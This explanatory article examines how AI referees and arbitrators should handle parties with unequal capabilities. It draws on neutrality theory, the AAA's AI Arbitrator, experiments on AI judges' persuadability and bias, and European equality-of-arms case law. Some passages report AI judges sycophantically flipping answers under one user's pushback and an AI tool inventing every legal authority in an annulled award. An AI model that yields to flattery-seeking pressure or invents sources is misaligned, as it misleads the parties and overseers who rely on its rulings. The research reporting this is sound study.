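# How an AI referee should treat parties with very unequal capabilities

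## What a referee is and what neutrality can mean

A referee is a person or machine that decides, or helps to decide, a dispute, a contest or a division of gains between parties. An AI referee is an AI system in that role. A judge is a referee whose decisions are backed by the state. An arbitrator is a private referee whose decision the parties have agreed to accept, often in a contract signed before the dispute arose. Lawyers call this decision an award, and courts will normally enforce it. A mediator helps the parties reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. The official who scores bids for a public contract and the software that runs an auction are also referees.

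Referees owe the parties neutrality. When the parties are similar, that mostly means treating them alike. But when a phone company faces a customer, or a tax office faces a taxpayer, treating both alike can favor the stronger party, so it is not obvious what a neutral referee should do.

Capability is a party's power to argue, gather evidence, bargain or wait. The merits are the facts and rules that ought to decide the case, as opposed to how well each side presents them. The stronger party is the one with more capability, and it may well be in the right. In a contest, the ability being tested is part of the merits. Speed should decide a footrace because the race exists to find the fastest runner. In a dispute over a bill, arguing faster should not help a party win.

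### What makes parties unequal

Suppose a customer disputes a 900-euro phone bill for data used abroad. The contract requires the company to send a warning message before such charges build up, and the customer says none came. A cheap AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts for a party, argues the customer's case. The company has lawyers, complete records and a frontier model, one of the most capable available.

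The company has more money than the customer, who could spend more on a lawyer than the bill is worth. The difference in information matters more here, because the company holds the log that shows whether the message went out, and the customer may not know the log exists. The company's lawyers are also skilled, having argued the same clause many times. The company can also wait longer, because an open file costs it almost nothing, while a customer without a working phone line will soon be ready to settle on poor terms.

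*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes that may follow when parties differ on three dimensions: their access to AI agents, the quality of those agents, and how many they have.

Availability is whether a party can use an agent at all. It depends on structural conditions (whether a product exists, whether it is legal and whether the infrastructure is in place) and practical ones (price, language and digital literacy). Quality covers an agent's core intelligence, speed, reliability, tool use and disposition, which Sharp and colleagues define as behavioural tendencies such as aggressiveness in a negotiation. They expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality. The phone bill example fits that expectation, because even a brilliant agent on the customer's side would lack a connection to the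 company's message log. Quantity is how many agents a party can run. Many agents can pursue many lines at once, so the company could draft twenty defences in parallel and file the best. But near-identical agents produce overlapping work, and several limited but varied agents sometimes outperform a single stronger one.

Sharp and colleagues argue that this is more than the old gap between good and bad tools because agents are delegates. Running many of them is closer to directing a workforce than to owning a better tool, and agents also deal with each other directly, so a contest between people can turn into a contest between their agents. They also allow for the opposite effect, in which cheap and capable agents do work that once needed expensive experts. Both effects can apply to the phone customer, who is better off than with no agent but still far behind the company. Sharp and colleagues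 leave open what distribution of agents would be fair, though they note that societies already tolerate large disparities in access to legal advice. A referee has a narrower problem than society does, because it only has to decide what effect the parties' inequality should be allowed to have on the result, not make them equal in general.

### Three meanings of neutrality

Rubenstein (2002), in *The Concept of Equality in Civil Procedure*, argued that there are several kinds of procedural equality, which he sorted into three forms. There are likewise different kinds of neutrality.

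Same-treatment neutrality means applying identical rules to both parties, whoever they are. In the phone case, the referee gives each side the same deadline and page limit, and offers no hints. American federal courts lean this way. The LPE Project's *LPE of Civil Procedure* explains that a single set of rules governs most federal civil actions, so a resident's constitutional claim against the mayor follows much the same procedure as an antitrust suit by Coca-Cola against Pepsi. Under this approach, the referee never has to judge who is weak, and nobody gains by pretending to be. But it disadvantages a party that cannot use the rules. If the customer's agent complains about the price and never asks for the log, the referee has no evidence to weigh against the company's account, and the company wins even if it sent no warning.

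Equal-opportunity neutrality means giving each party a real chance to present its case, which may take unequal help. It is similar to the legal principle of equality of arms, which says that no party may be at a substantial disadvantage against its opponent in presenting its case. Here the referee tells the customer that the warning is what matters and that the company has a record of it. The company gets no such advice because it does not need any. The usual worry is where the help should stop, because a referee that also suggests arguments has begun to act as one side's lawyer.

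Under merit-only neutrality, the result depends on the merits and not on the parties' capability. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, says that a just procedure maximises the effect of the parties' merits positions on the outcome and minimises the effect of unrelated economic incentives. In the phone case, the referee must get to the log by whatever route works, and must give the same ruling whether a frontier model or a cheap one argued for the customer. The weaker party can still lose. If the log shows that the warning went out and the contract otherwise supports the charge, the customer pays.

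To state the differences exactly, let P(m, a, b) be the probability that the customer wins, where m is the merits, a is the customer's capability and b is the company's.

- Under same-treatment neutrality the referee uses one function P for all comers, but P may rise with a and fall with b as steeply as it likes.
- Under equal-opportunity neutrality the referee raises a to at least the level that a party needs to put its case. Above that floor, the gap between a and b may still count.
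- Under merit-only neutrality P must stay constant when a and b change and m does not.

We can test the merit-only condition by keeping the facts fixed, swapping the advocates and checking whether the verdict changes. This test suits AI referees well because a model can judge the same case repeatedly. A judge's persuadability is how much its decision changes when the advocates are swapped. Passing the test doesn't show that a verdict is correct, since a referee that always found for the company would also pass.

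The three meanings of neutrality do not always conflict. A referee that could read the log itself, and that ignored eloquence on both sides, would treat the parties identically and still decide on the merits. The meanings conflict when the referee learns about the merits only from what the parties choose to say. It then cannot tell a weak presentation from a weak case, so it must help one side, investigate on its own, or accept that some sound claims will fail.

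A referee can also give both parties an equal opportunity to make their case and still decide wrongly on the merits. Suppose the customer obtains the log after the referee's hint, and it shows no warning. The company's model replies with an ingenious but mistaken reading of the contract, under which no warning was due. The customer's agent has every chance to answer but answers badly. If the referee then finds for the company, the wrong party has won even though the customer had a real hearing. Conversely, a referee that fetched the log and ruled within a minute might be right about the 900 euros without having given either side an opportunity to speak.

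Merit-only neutrality is also limited, because it presupposes a right answer. If the log is lost and the two sides haggle over a goodwill credit, they may settle anywhere between nothing and 900 euros, and the contract does not fix the amount. A referee that steers such a bargain needs another standard for what each side should get.

### The referee's instruments

The most direct way for a referee to address inequality is to help the weaker party, for example by explaining the issue to a customer, telling them which document to ask for, or giving them a better agent. This is levelling up, which raises the weaker party's capability without changing the stronger party's.

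The burden of proof is the rule that decides who loses when the evidence leaves a point unsettled. If nobody can establish whether the warning went out, this rule alone determines who bears the 900 euros. It can also affect the parties unequally even when its wording treats them the same. For example, a rule that whoever keeps the records must produce them doesn't name either party, but in a dispute between a phone company and its customer it will nearly always bind the company.

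A referee can change how it weighs arguments, for instance by reducing both filings to their bare claims and evidence before it considers them. This makes polish less useful to everyone. A handicap goes further and makes winning harder for the stronger party, or easier for the weaker, at the same level of performance. Golf has handicaps, and a public buyer may give small firms a price advantage when it compares bids. Handicaps are harder to defend in a dispute about facts, because one large enough to offset the stronger party's skill may also make that party lose when it is right.

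When parties bargain, much of the outcome depends on the baseline. Each side compares an offer with its disagreement point, which is what it gets if they reach no bargain. A customer whose line stays disconnected until the dispute ends will accept a worse deal than one whose line the referee has ordered restored, even if both argue their cases equally well.

The last issue is the choice of referee. A company that brings a thousand disputes before the same model is a repeat player and can learn which arguments work there, whereas the customer appears only once.

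### An AI referee in service

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private disputes, opened its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. Its press release, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limited the system to two-party construction disputes decided on documents, without a live hearing. The developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump. The association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, now also offers it for commercial cases, with the same two-party and documents-only limits. Both parties must opt in.

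That page and the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in the version of 18 February, set out the procedure:

1. The claimant files online, describes the dispute, states the sum and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the AI-led process. If it declines, the claimant gets the fee back, and where the parties already have an agreement to use the association, the case moves to its traditional arbitration.
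2. The claimant and then the respondent file arguments, evidence and legal authority, with ten business days for each turn, and the claimant may reply. The model summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct what it has written.
3. The model produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline, each side's position and the key issues. The parties comment, and their comments go to the human arbitrator, whom the model has picked from the association's roster. A party may object to that person for bias or lack of diligence.
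4. The model analyses the key issues, and the human arbitrator edits or comments on the result. The parties never see this analysis.
5. The model drafts an award with brief reasons, which may include damages, lawyers' fees and a division of costs. The parties do not see the draft either. The human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs and issues the award, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

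According to the product page, a human always decides. Under the rules, both parties consent to the model making "a preliminary decision", which describes the process more accurately because the human arbitrator works from a complete draft. Courts have begun to limit how much arbitrators can rely on AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) discusses *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (April 2026), a case unconnected with the association's system, in which the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because an AI tool had invented every legal authority in it. The court held that an arbitrator may use AI for assistance but may not let it drive the decision.

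Of the three meanings of neutrality, the AI Arbitrator mostly follows same treatment. Deadlines and fees are the same for both sides, and the model and the human arbitrator consider only what the parties submit. The comment stage adds some equal opportunity, because a party can correct a summary that misstates a clumsy filing. But the rules don't provide for anyone to tell a party that it has missed its best argument or failed to ask for a document. If a respondent files nothing, the case goes on without it.

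There is little evidence of how well the system performs. As of March 2026 it had not issued an award, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association advertises costs 35 to 45 per cent lower and decisions 20 to 25 per cent faster. It also sells a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision on its own submission. A party can therefore practise on a system closely related to the referee, while its opponent may never have tried the tool.

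The phone customer could not bring the 900-euro dispute here today, because consumer cases are not eligible and the filing fee alone exceeds the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association expects the tool to eventually handle consumer and employment disputes, which are usually between a company and a single person.

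## How far skilled advocacy and status sway AI judges

Researchers have swapped the advocates in a case to test whether language models judge only on the merits, and every model they tried failed to some degree. Other experiments test whether people and models favour a party that sounds powerful or one that seems to deserve sympathy. The results differ because a judge can ignore who a party is and still side with whoever argues better.

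### Measuring persuadability

Hearing the parties is pointless if the judge never responds to a good argument, but skill decides the case if the judge always sides with the better speaker. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured where language models fall between these extremes. They chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Because competent judges had disagreed, neither answer was plainly wrong, and an advocate could affect the outcome.

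Suttle and Lillis used four models of differing skill as advocates: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 arguments in all. For each trial, Suttle and Lillis drew a case at random, took each side's argument from a different advocate, and shuffled the order. They gave the same material to 20 judge set-ups, made up of ten models or close pairs of models, each in one version that reasons at length before answering and another that reasons little or not at all.

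For any two advocates, they define a judge's pairwise persuadability as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials that each advocate won against the other, and n is the number of trials between them. Chance decides which side each advocate argues, so neither gets the better cases on average. A judge unmoved by advocacy would give each about half the wins, and p₂ would be close to 0. If one advocate won every trial, p₂ would be 0.5.

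Suppose GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o meet 200 times before the same judge, and GPT-5.1 wins 140 to 60. The gap is 80 wins, so p₂ is 80 / 400, or 0.2. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's win rate, 70 per cent. To get a single figure for each judge, Suttle and Lillis add up the gaps for all six pairs of advocates and divide by twice the total number of trials.

### How much the better advocate gained

All 20 judges were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Across all pairs of advocates, the better one won about 58 to 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the best advocate met the worst, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of trials. The widest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. A phone customer with the weaker agent could expect to win as few as one in ten evenly balanced disputes before the most persuadable judge, and about one in three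 before a more resistant one.

The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the harder judges to sway. The better advocate won 60 to 63 per cent of trials on average when one of them was the judge, and 64 to 70 per cent when the judge was a DeepSeek model or the larger Qwen model, all of which anyone can download and run. Size does not fully explain the difference, since some of the smallest models were also hard to sway.

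The cases were deliberately hard, and advocacy should matter less where the law gives a clear answer. Suttle and Lillis also did not put the same arguments to senior lawyers or judges, so the results show that AI judges do not decide purely on the merits, but not that they do worse than people.

### The order of the arguments

Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. The order has no legal meaning, but reversing it changed the outcome in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the judge. Fewer than half of the judges consistently favoured either the first or the second position. For the others, the changes went both ways and largely cancelled out, so checking how often the first party wins would have missed them.

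Some of these changes may be noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. When the judges decided the cases without arguments, they gave their most common answer in 71 to 97 per cent of runs. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order has an effect beyond this noise. Their conclusion is convincing for the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons longer, because it gave its most common answer in 97 per cent of runs without arguments, but 18 per cent of its outcomes changed with the order.

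The conclusion is weaker for the most consistent judges. A model that gives its usual answer 92 per cent of the time can give different answers in up to 15 per cent of pairs of runs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Gemini 3.1 Pro is that consistent, and 11 per cent of its outcomes changed after the reversal, which is within that range.

### Firm judgment or random choice

A judge can have a low persuadability score because it formed its own view of the case and kept to it, or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and chooses more or less at random. Either way, each advocate wins about half the time. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest average score of all when set to minimal reasoning. Reversing the order changed 58 per cent of its outcomes, more than random choice would, which suggests that its low score did not reflect independent judgement.

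Suttle and Lillis ran one-sided trials to tell the two causes apart. The judge first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received the case again with a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side it had rejected. A judge with a firm view should mostly repeat its answer, while one that cannot weigh arguments will tend to switch sides because it has nothing with which to counter the argument it was given.

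The table shows six of the judges. The first two columns of figures come from trials in which the advocates saw only the facts and the legal question. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the follow-up tests, so the last two figures in that model's row are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Judge | Better advocate wins, average of all pairs | Better advocate wins, most unequal pair | Outcome changes when order is reversed | Answer changes after one-sided argument |
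|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 70% | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The first three judges seem to form their own views, since one-sided arguments rarely persuaded them. Such arguments persuaded GPT-5 nano in 82 per cent of trials, so its low persuadability with two advocates probably reflects random choice. DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B can tell a better argument from a worse one but have little resistance to persuasion, so a party with a superior advocate benefits most from having them as judges.

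In a second version of the one-sided trials, the judge saw its own earlier answer followed by a user's argument against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 55 per cent of these trials, instead of 11 per cent. Suttle and Lillis link this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. Having two opposing parties largely prevents the problem, because there is no single user to agree with. It could return if a referee announced a provisional view and then heard from only one party.

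### Legal content and rhetorical form

Whether a judge is wrong to be swayed by an advocate depends on what sways the judge. An advocate may improve the decision by finding a legal point that the judge would have missed, but better prose shouldn't make the same point count for more.

Suttle and Lillis tested whether stronger models won by finding better points. They gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. If better points explained the gap, the summary should have helped weaker models catch up. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. In a more direct test, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against a copy of itself before four different judges, with only one copy given the summary. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, taking 51 to 68 per cent of trials, and GPT-4o gained more from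 the summary than GPT-5.1 did. Legal content therefore matters, but supplying it closed only a little of the gap between advocates. This suggests that a referee would do little to even the contest by pointing the weaker party to its best arguments, at least where both sides already have the facts.

A comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. Language models know more American law than Irish law. Suttle and Lillis reasoned that if judges were easier to persuade where they knew the law better, they must be responding partly to its substance. The judges were easier to persuade in the American cases than in the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. But the difference was significant in only 13, and with five cases per country, one unusual case could have a large effect.

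Clear writing can also help a judge for legitimate reasons. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a plaintiff who writes more clearly makes its claims and requested remedies more explicit. The study used Kimi-K2.5 as its main judge and included tests with a stronger plaintiff or defendant.

Human readers only partly agreed with the AI judges about which advocates were persuasive. Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates compare 180 pairs of arguments. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, little better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last. The AI judges were therefore responding to something in the writing that these readers did not value. This may partly be the number of separate points an advocate made. All four Qwen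 set-ups tended to side with the advocate who made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro tended to side with the one who made fewer.

### Signs of power in consumer disputes

A company often sounds more powerful than its customer, whatever the quality of its argument, because it quotes rules, offers compensation and writes at length. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such cues influence the people who judge online disputes. They took 100 real consumer-merchant disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review platform whose users vote on which side is more reasonable. The users had sided with the consumer in half of them.

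The researchers then added or changed one cue at a time while keeping the core facts the same. In a dispute over a crowded new bakery, for example, one version of the merchant's reply included an extra line about free snacks for customers who could not get in. Fifty people each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale, from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the consumer.

Among the half of participants who judged without help, five of the ten cues moved judgments towards the merchant: citing rules, threatening consequences, offering compensation, using technical terms and writing more. The first three helped the merchant even when they appeared in the consumer's statement. Participants took a merchant's offer of compensation as a sign of sincerity, but one described a consumer's request for a discount as an unreasonable demand. The compensation cue had the largest effect,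 raising the share of "support the merchant" answers by 15.5 percentage points. The evidence is strongest for compensation and threats. The results for the other three cues would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing ten cues at once.

The other 25 participants also saw a suggested verdict with reasons, which they believed came from an AI system. In fact, the researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance from the votes and comments of Dianping users, so that the quirks of a particular model would not affect the experiment. The suggestions changed the biases in both directions:

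- They reduced the pull of threats, compensation, technical terms and length. In disputes with a threat, support for the consumer was 12.1 points higher than among people who judged alone.
- They amplified the effect of citing rules. In those disputes, support for the merchant was 8.3 points higher than among people who judged alone.
- They introduced a bias towards the merchant when a statement cited an outside source, even though the added links led nowhere. One participant said that citations seemed more trustworthy because the AI had verified them.

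Suggested verdicts moved people towards siding with the consumer when the reasons given criticised the losing side's case, but had no significant effect when the reasons only praised the winning side's case.

A real AI adviser might help less than the advice in *Power Echoes* did. Li and colleagues used the same suggested verdict for every version of a dispute, so the added cues could not affect the advice. A real model would read the cues too, and they might sway it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested models that grade general answers, not legal disputes, for 12 biases, including sensitivity to an answer's length and to signs of authority. Even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several of them. *Power Echoes* therefore shows how people respond to consistent advice that they attribute to AI, but not whether a model's advice would stay the same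 when the cues change.

### Sympathy, wealth and status

Weaker parties sometimes have an advantage because human judges may feel for them. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested whether a sympathetic party also sways a language model, by repeating an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 American federal judges. The case was an appeal against a war crimes conviction. In one version the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His attitude was not supposed to matter legally. The experiment also varied whether an earlier decision supported the conviction or undermined it.

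The human judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant and paid little attention to the earlier decision. GPT-4o followed the earlier decision and was not swayed by sympathy, much like the law students in a follow-up study. When the earlier decision supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while most of the human judges overturned it. Telling the model to take sympathy into account did not make it more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant.

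GPT-4o may have missed the cues because the trial judgment was too long for it and it worked partly from summaries. Posner and Saran acknowledge that the summaries may have left out subtle signs of sympathy. They reran the experiment on newer models, some of which could read the full documents. Four of the eight set-ups that did so responded to how the defendant was portrayed, though one of these treated the sympathetic defendant more harshly. Like human judges, Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic defendant at both randomness settings tested. GPT-4.1 did so at one setting, and Gemini 3 Pro did not respond to the portrayal.

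The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), comes closer to testing wealth and status. It used a car accident dispute that an earlier study had put to 61 federal judges. The sympathetic party might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer, or one might inherit a small house and the other a large estate. The judge had to decide whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska applied. Kansas law limited the injured woman's damages for pain and similar harm to $250,000, while Nebraska law allowed the full $750,000.

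GPT-5 gave the answer that the experimenters considered legally correct in all 200 runs, against 52 per cent for the human judges. Sympathy did not sway GPT-5, the human judges or any of the seven other models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and the two that had shown the human pattern in the war crimes case. But the human judges, unlike GPT-5, leaned towards full compensation. They applied the Kansas limit in 31 per cent of decisions, when following the law would have meant applying it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest that they wanted to do justice to a badly injured plaintiff, and that one of the legal tests in the experiment may have left room for that. A weak party is safer from prejudice before a judge like GPT-5, but loses any relief that a human judge's discretion might have provided.

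A model that ignores sympathy may still respond to skilled advocacy. In both of these experiments the quality of the briefs stayed the same, and the car accident case had a fairly clear legal answer. Suttle and Lillis varied the advocates in cases without a clear answer, and found that even GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro favoured the better advocate. The car accident study also cannot isolate the effect of wealth, because the poorer party was more admirable in other respects.

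Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, asked 16 models to pass sentence in cases based on 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's education or wealth, to see whether it consistently raised or lowered the sentence. Across 65 kinds of detail, they found bias in all the models, most pronounced for demographic traits. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer. More accurate predictions of the real sentences were associated with more bias, as one would expect if models learn the habits of the courts along with the law. These overall findings cover many traits besides wealth, and they concern sentencing rather than disputes between a strong party and a weak one.

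An appeal for sympathy can also backfire. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in American criminal cases, varying the defendant's background and courtroom statement across 432,000 decisions. Emotional statements could hurt the defendant, because jurors might read them as evidence of guilt or inconsistency. The ideology assigned to a juror also strongly affected how severe the verdict was.

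Researchers have only partly tested newer models. The most recent judges in Suttle and Lillis's tests were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the most recent models in Posner and Saran's were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, which could be better judges but also better advocates. How easily a judge is persuaded depends on both abilities, so these scores cannot be assumed to apply to the newer models.

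## Equality of arms in law

Courts' main doctrine for dealing with unequal parties is equality of arms. Much of it comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights. The court treats equality of arms as part of the right to a fair hearing under Article 6 of the Convention. Its judgments protect a party's chance to be heard, but they do not require both sides to have the same money or equally good lawyers.

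### The missing witness in Dombo Beheer

Dombo Beheer, a Dutch company, said that its bank's branch manager had orally agreed in December 1980 to raise its credit by 1.6 million guilders. The bank said it had agreed only in principle and was still waiting for Dombo's accounts. Dombo sued and had to prove the agreement. Only the branch manager and Dombo's managing director had attended the decisive meeting.

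Dutch law at the time did not let a party testify in its own case. The Arnhem Court of Appeal treated Dombo's managing director as the party itself and refused to hear him. Dombo said it had since dismissed him, but the judge considered the dismissal a sham to let him testify. The bank's branch manager could testify because he was only an employee, and Dombo lost the case.

In *Case of Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held by five votes to four that the proceedings had been unfair. The court said each party must have "a reasonable opportunity to present his case", including evidence, under conditions that do not put that party at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. The men who negotiated for the two sides had done so on an equal footing, and the court found it difficult to see why only one of them should be allowed to give evidence.

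Applying the same rule to both sides can breach equality of arms. The Dutch courts applied a rule that barred parties from testifying in their own case. It hurt Dombo because one man effectively was the company, while the bank could send an employee. Dutch legislators had the same problem in mind when they abolished the rule in 1988. They gave the example of an individual who may not testify but faces an organisation that can call its own staff as "third parties", although the staff's word is just as doubtful.

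Judge Martens, who dissented, feared that the majority's wording might require courts to adapt their rules until both parties had equal chances of success. He thought the principle guaranteed only a formal equality, an equal opportunity to present arguments and evidence, and that Dombo had been given that opportunity. It had filed extensive pleadings and called six other witnesses, and the Dutch judges were free to discount a bank employee's testimony. He also noted that the Arnhem court had relied mainly on the lack of a written record of such a large loan.

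That last point casts doubt on whether the missing testimony changed the result, but the majority's test does not depend on that. The court refused to compensate Dombo for losing the case, because the director's evidence might only have produced two conflicting accounts. Dombo had shown that it lacked a fair opportunity, not that it should have won. The court therefore enforced equal-opportunity neutrality and left the merits to the Dutch judges.

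legalblog.ie's *Equality of Arms* lists some simpler breaches. In one case, a party was never served with its opponent's appeal and so could not respond. In another, time limits stopped running for only one of the parties. A referee that treated both sides identically would have avoided these errors.

### Access that works in practice

Johanna Airey, a former shop assistant with four children, wanted a judicial separation from her husband, whom she accused of violence. Ireland did not allow divorce, and only the High Court could grant a separation. A contested case cost between £800 and £1,200 in lawyers' fees and expenses, or 20 to 30 weeks of her take-home pay in 1978. Ireland had no legal aid for civil cases, and no solicitor would act for her. The Irish government argued that she was free to go to court without a lawyer.

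In *Case of Airey v. Ireland* (1979), the court said that the Convention protects rights that are "practical and effective", not "theoretical or illusory". Without a lawyer, Airey would have had to deal with complicated law, prove cruelty, and find and question witnesses while emotionally involved in the dispute. The court thought it most improbable that she could do this effectively, even with the help Irish judges gave to people without lawyers. It also noted that the person seeking the separation had a lawyer in all 255 cases begun between 1972 and 1978.

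The government objected that Airey's poverty, not any act of the state, had kept her out of court. The court answered that a practical obstacle can breach the Convention just as a legal one can, and that a state must sometimes act to remove it. But the court did not require free lawyers in every civil case, because some people can manage alone and a state may choose other means, such as simplifying the procedure. Ireland introduced civil legal aid in 1980, according to the Council of Europe's *Airey v. Ireland*.

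Airey's main problem was that she could not present a case at all, whoever represented her husband. *Case of Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005) also involved an extreme gap between the two sides. Helen Steel, who at times earned about £65 a week in a bar, and David Morris, an unemployed single father, belonged to a small campaign group that had distributed a leaflet attacking McDonald's. The company sued them for libel. English law provided no legal aid for libel cases and required the defendants to prove that the leaflet's statements were true.

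The trial lasted 313 court days, the longest in English history, with oral evidence from 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents. Experienced libel lawyers represented McDonald's throughout, at an estimated cost of more than £10 million. Steel and Morris raised about £40,000 in donations and had occasional help from volunteer lawyers, but conducted most of the trial themselves. Daily transcripts cost about £750, so for part of the trial Steel and Morris bought cheaper copies that arrived three weeks after the testimony, which made it harder to question later witnesses.

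The Strasbourg court asked how much was at stake for the two campaigners, how complex the law and procedure were, and how well they could represent themselves. Courts had ordered them to pay £36,000 and £40,000, large sums for people on their incomes. They were articulate and had proved some of their statements, and the government argued that this showed they could cope. The judges who heard their case had made many allowances for them. The Strasbourg court decided that neither these allowances nor the volunteers' help could replace sustained work by an experienced lawyer, and that the gap in legal assistance had made the trial unfair.

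In the same judgment, the court said that a state need not use public money to secure "total equality of arms". One side may have better lawyers than the other, as long as each has a reasonable opportunity to present its case and neither is at a substantial disadvantage. The court distinguished an earlier libel case, *McVicar v. the United Kingdom*, in which it had found no breach. The defendant in that case was an experienced journalist who had to prove a single main allegation in a trial of just over two weeks, and a specialist solicitor had represented him before the trial and on appeal. The British government read its defeat narrowly. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, quotes the minister Lord Falconer as telling Parliament that the government did not intend to extend legal aid to defamation cases generally.

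### Procedural equality and equality of means

A party may also have a disadvantage that the referee did not cause. Duško Tadić, convicted of crimes in the Bosnian war, raised this problem before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Most of his witnesses lived in Republika Srpska, the Serb-controlled part of Bosnia, where he said the authorities had obstructed his lawyers. Most prosecution witnesses lived in western Europe and North America, where governments cooperated. His lawyers asked for "substantive equality", under which a trial could be unfair because of disadvantages outside the judges' control. The prosecution answered that both sides were entitled to equal access to the court's powers, but not to equal practical circumstances.

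In its appeal judgment, the ICTY (1999) held that the two sides must be equal before the judges. Because the tribunal had no police force and depended on states for evidence, it interpreted this principle more generously than national courts usually do. Judges had to grant "every practicable facility" within their powers when a party asked for help in presenting its case. They could summon witnesses, protect them, hear them by video link and order states to produce evidence. If these measures failed, they could suspend the trial.

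Tadić lost on this point because the trial judges had done almost everything his lawyers requested. They had allowed a long adjournment to trace witnesses, and the tribunal's president had written to the acting president of Republika Srpska for the defence. The appeal judges still accepted that a state's obstruction could keep away witnesses so important that a fair trial would be impossible.

Later rulings applied the same reasoning to money and staff. In 2008 the defendant Slobodan Praljak cited the prosecution's translation resources to argue for more of his own. The appeal judges replied that equality of arms "does not mean equality of resources", according to IRMCT's *Equality of arms*, a case-law collection kept by the tribunal's successor body. The tribunal for Rwanda likewise ruled in *Kayishema* that the defence has no right to the same means and resources as the prosecution, according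 to Human Rights Watch.

Under this approach, a referee must use the powers it has but need not correct every inequality between the parties. The referee in the phone dispute cannot change the price of a frontier model, but it can order the company to produce its message log if its rules give it that power. As AI gets cheaper, a referee may be able to correct more of the inequality, because the service that runs it could perhaps lend the customer a capable agent for very little money. The Tadić judgment supports such help only where the referee's rules already allow it.

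### When equal hearing time is unfair

The European Convention binds states, while most private arbitrators work under national arbitration laws. Many of these laws follow the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, which the United Nations trade law commission (UNCITRAL) issued in 1985 and amended in 2006. Article 18 requires arbitrators to treat the parties "with equality" and give each "a full opportunity of presenting his case". The parties cannot agree to give up these protections, and a court may cancel an award if a party was unable to present its case. According to the official commentary, Article 18 does not protect delaying tactics.

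The two requirements of Article 18 can conflict when arbitrators divide the time in a hearing. Monichino (2009) describes the "stop clock" or "chess clock" method. The arbitrators fix the length of the hearing, reserve some time for their own questions and divide the rest equally between the parties, subject to procedural fairness. Each party uses its share as it likes. This limits costs and prevents either side from using up the other's time.

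Suppose the phone dispute gets a two-hour hearing, with an hour for each side. The company needs 20 minutes to present its log and one witness. The customer needs 90 minutes to question that witness about how the log works and to call an expert who says the warning never reached the phone. The company would have 40 minutes to spare, while the customer would have to drop a third of their case. Giving the company 30 minutes and the customer 90 would let both finish within the same two hours.

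The law firm CMS also warns in *Ensuring equality of arms and fairness in International Arbitration* (2020) that equal hearing time creates inequality when one party's case is more nuanced or needs many witnesses. It argues that fairness calls for time in proportion to need. Fieldfisher, another law firm, writes that equal treatment in arbitration does not necessarily mean identical treatment.

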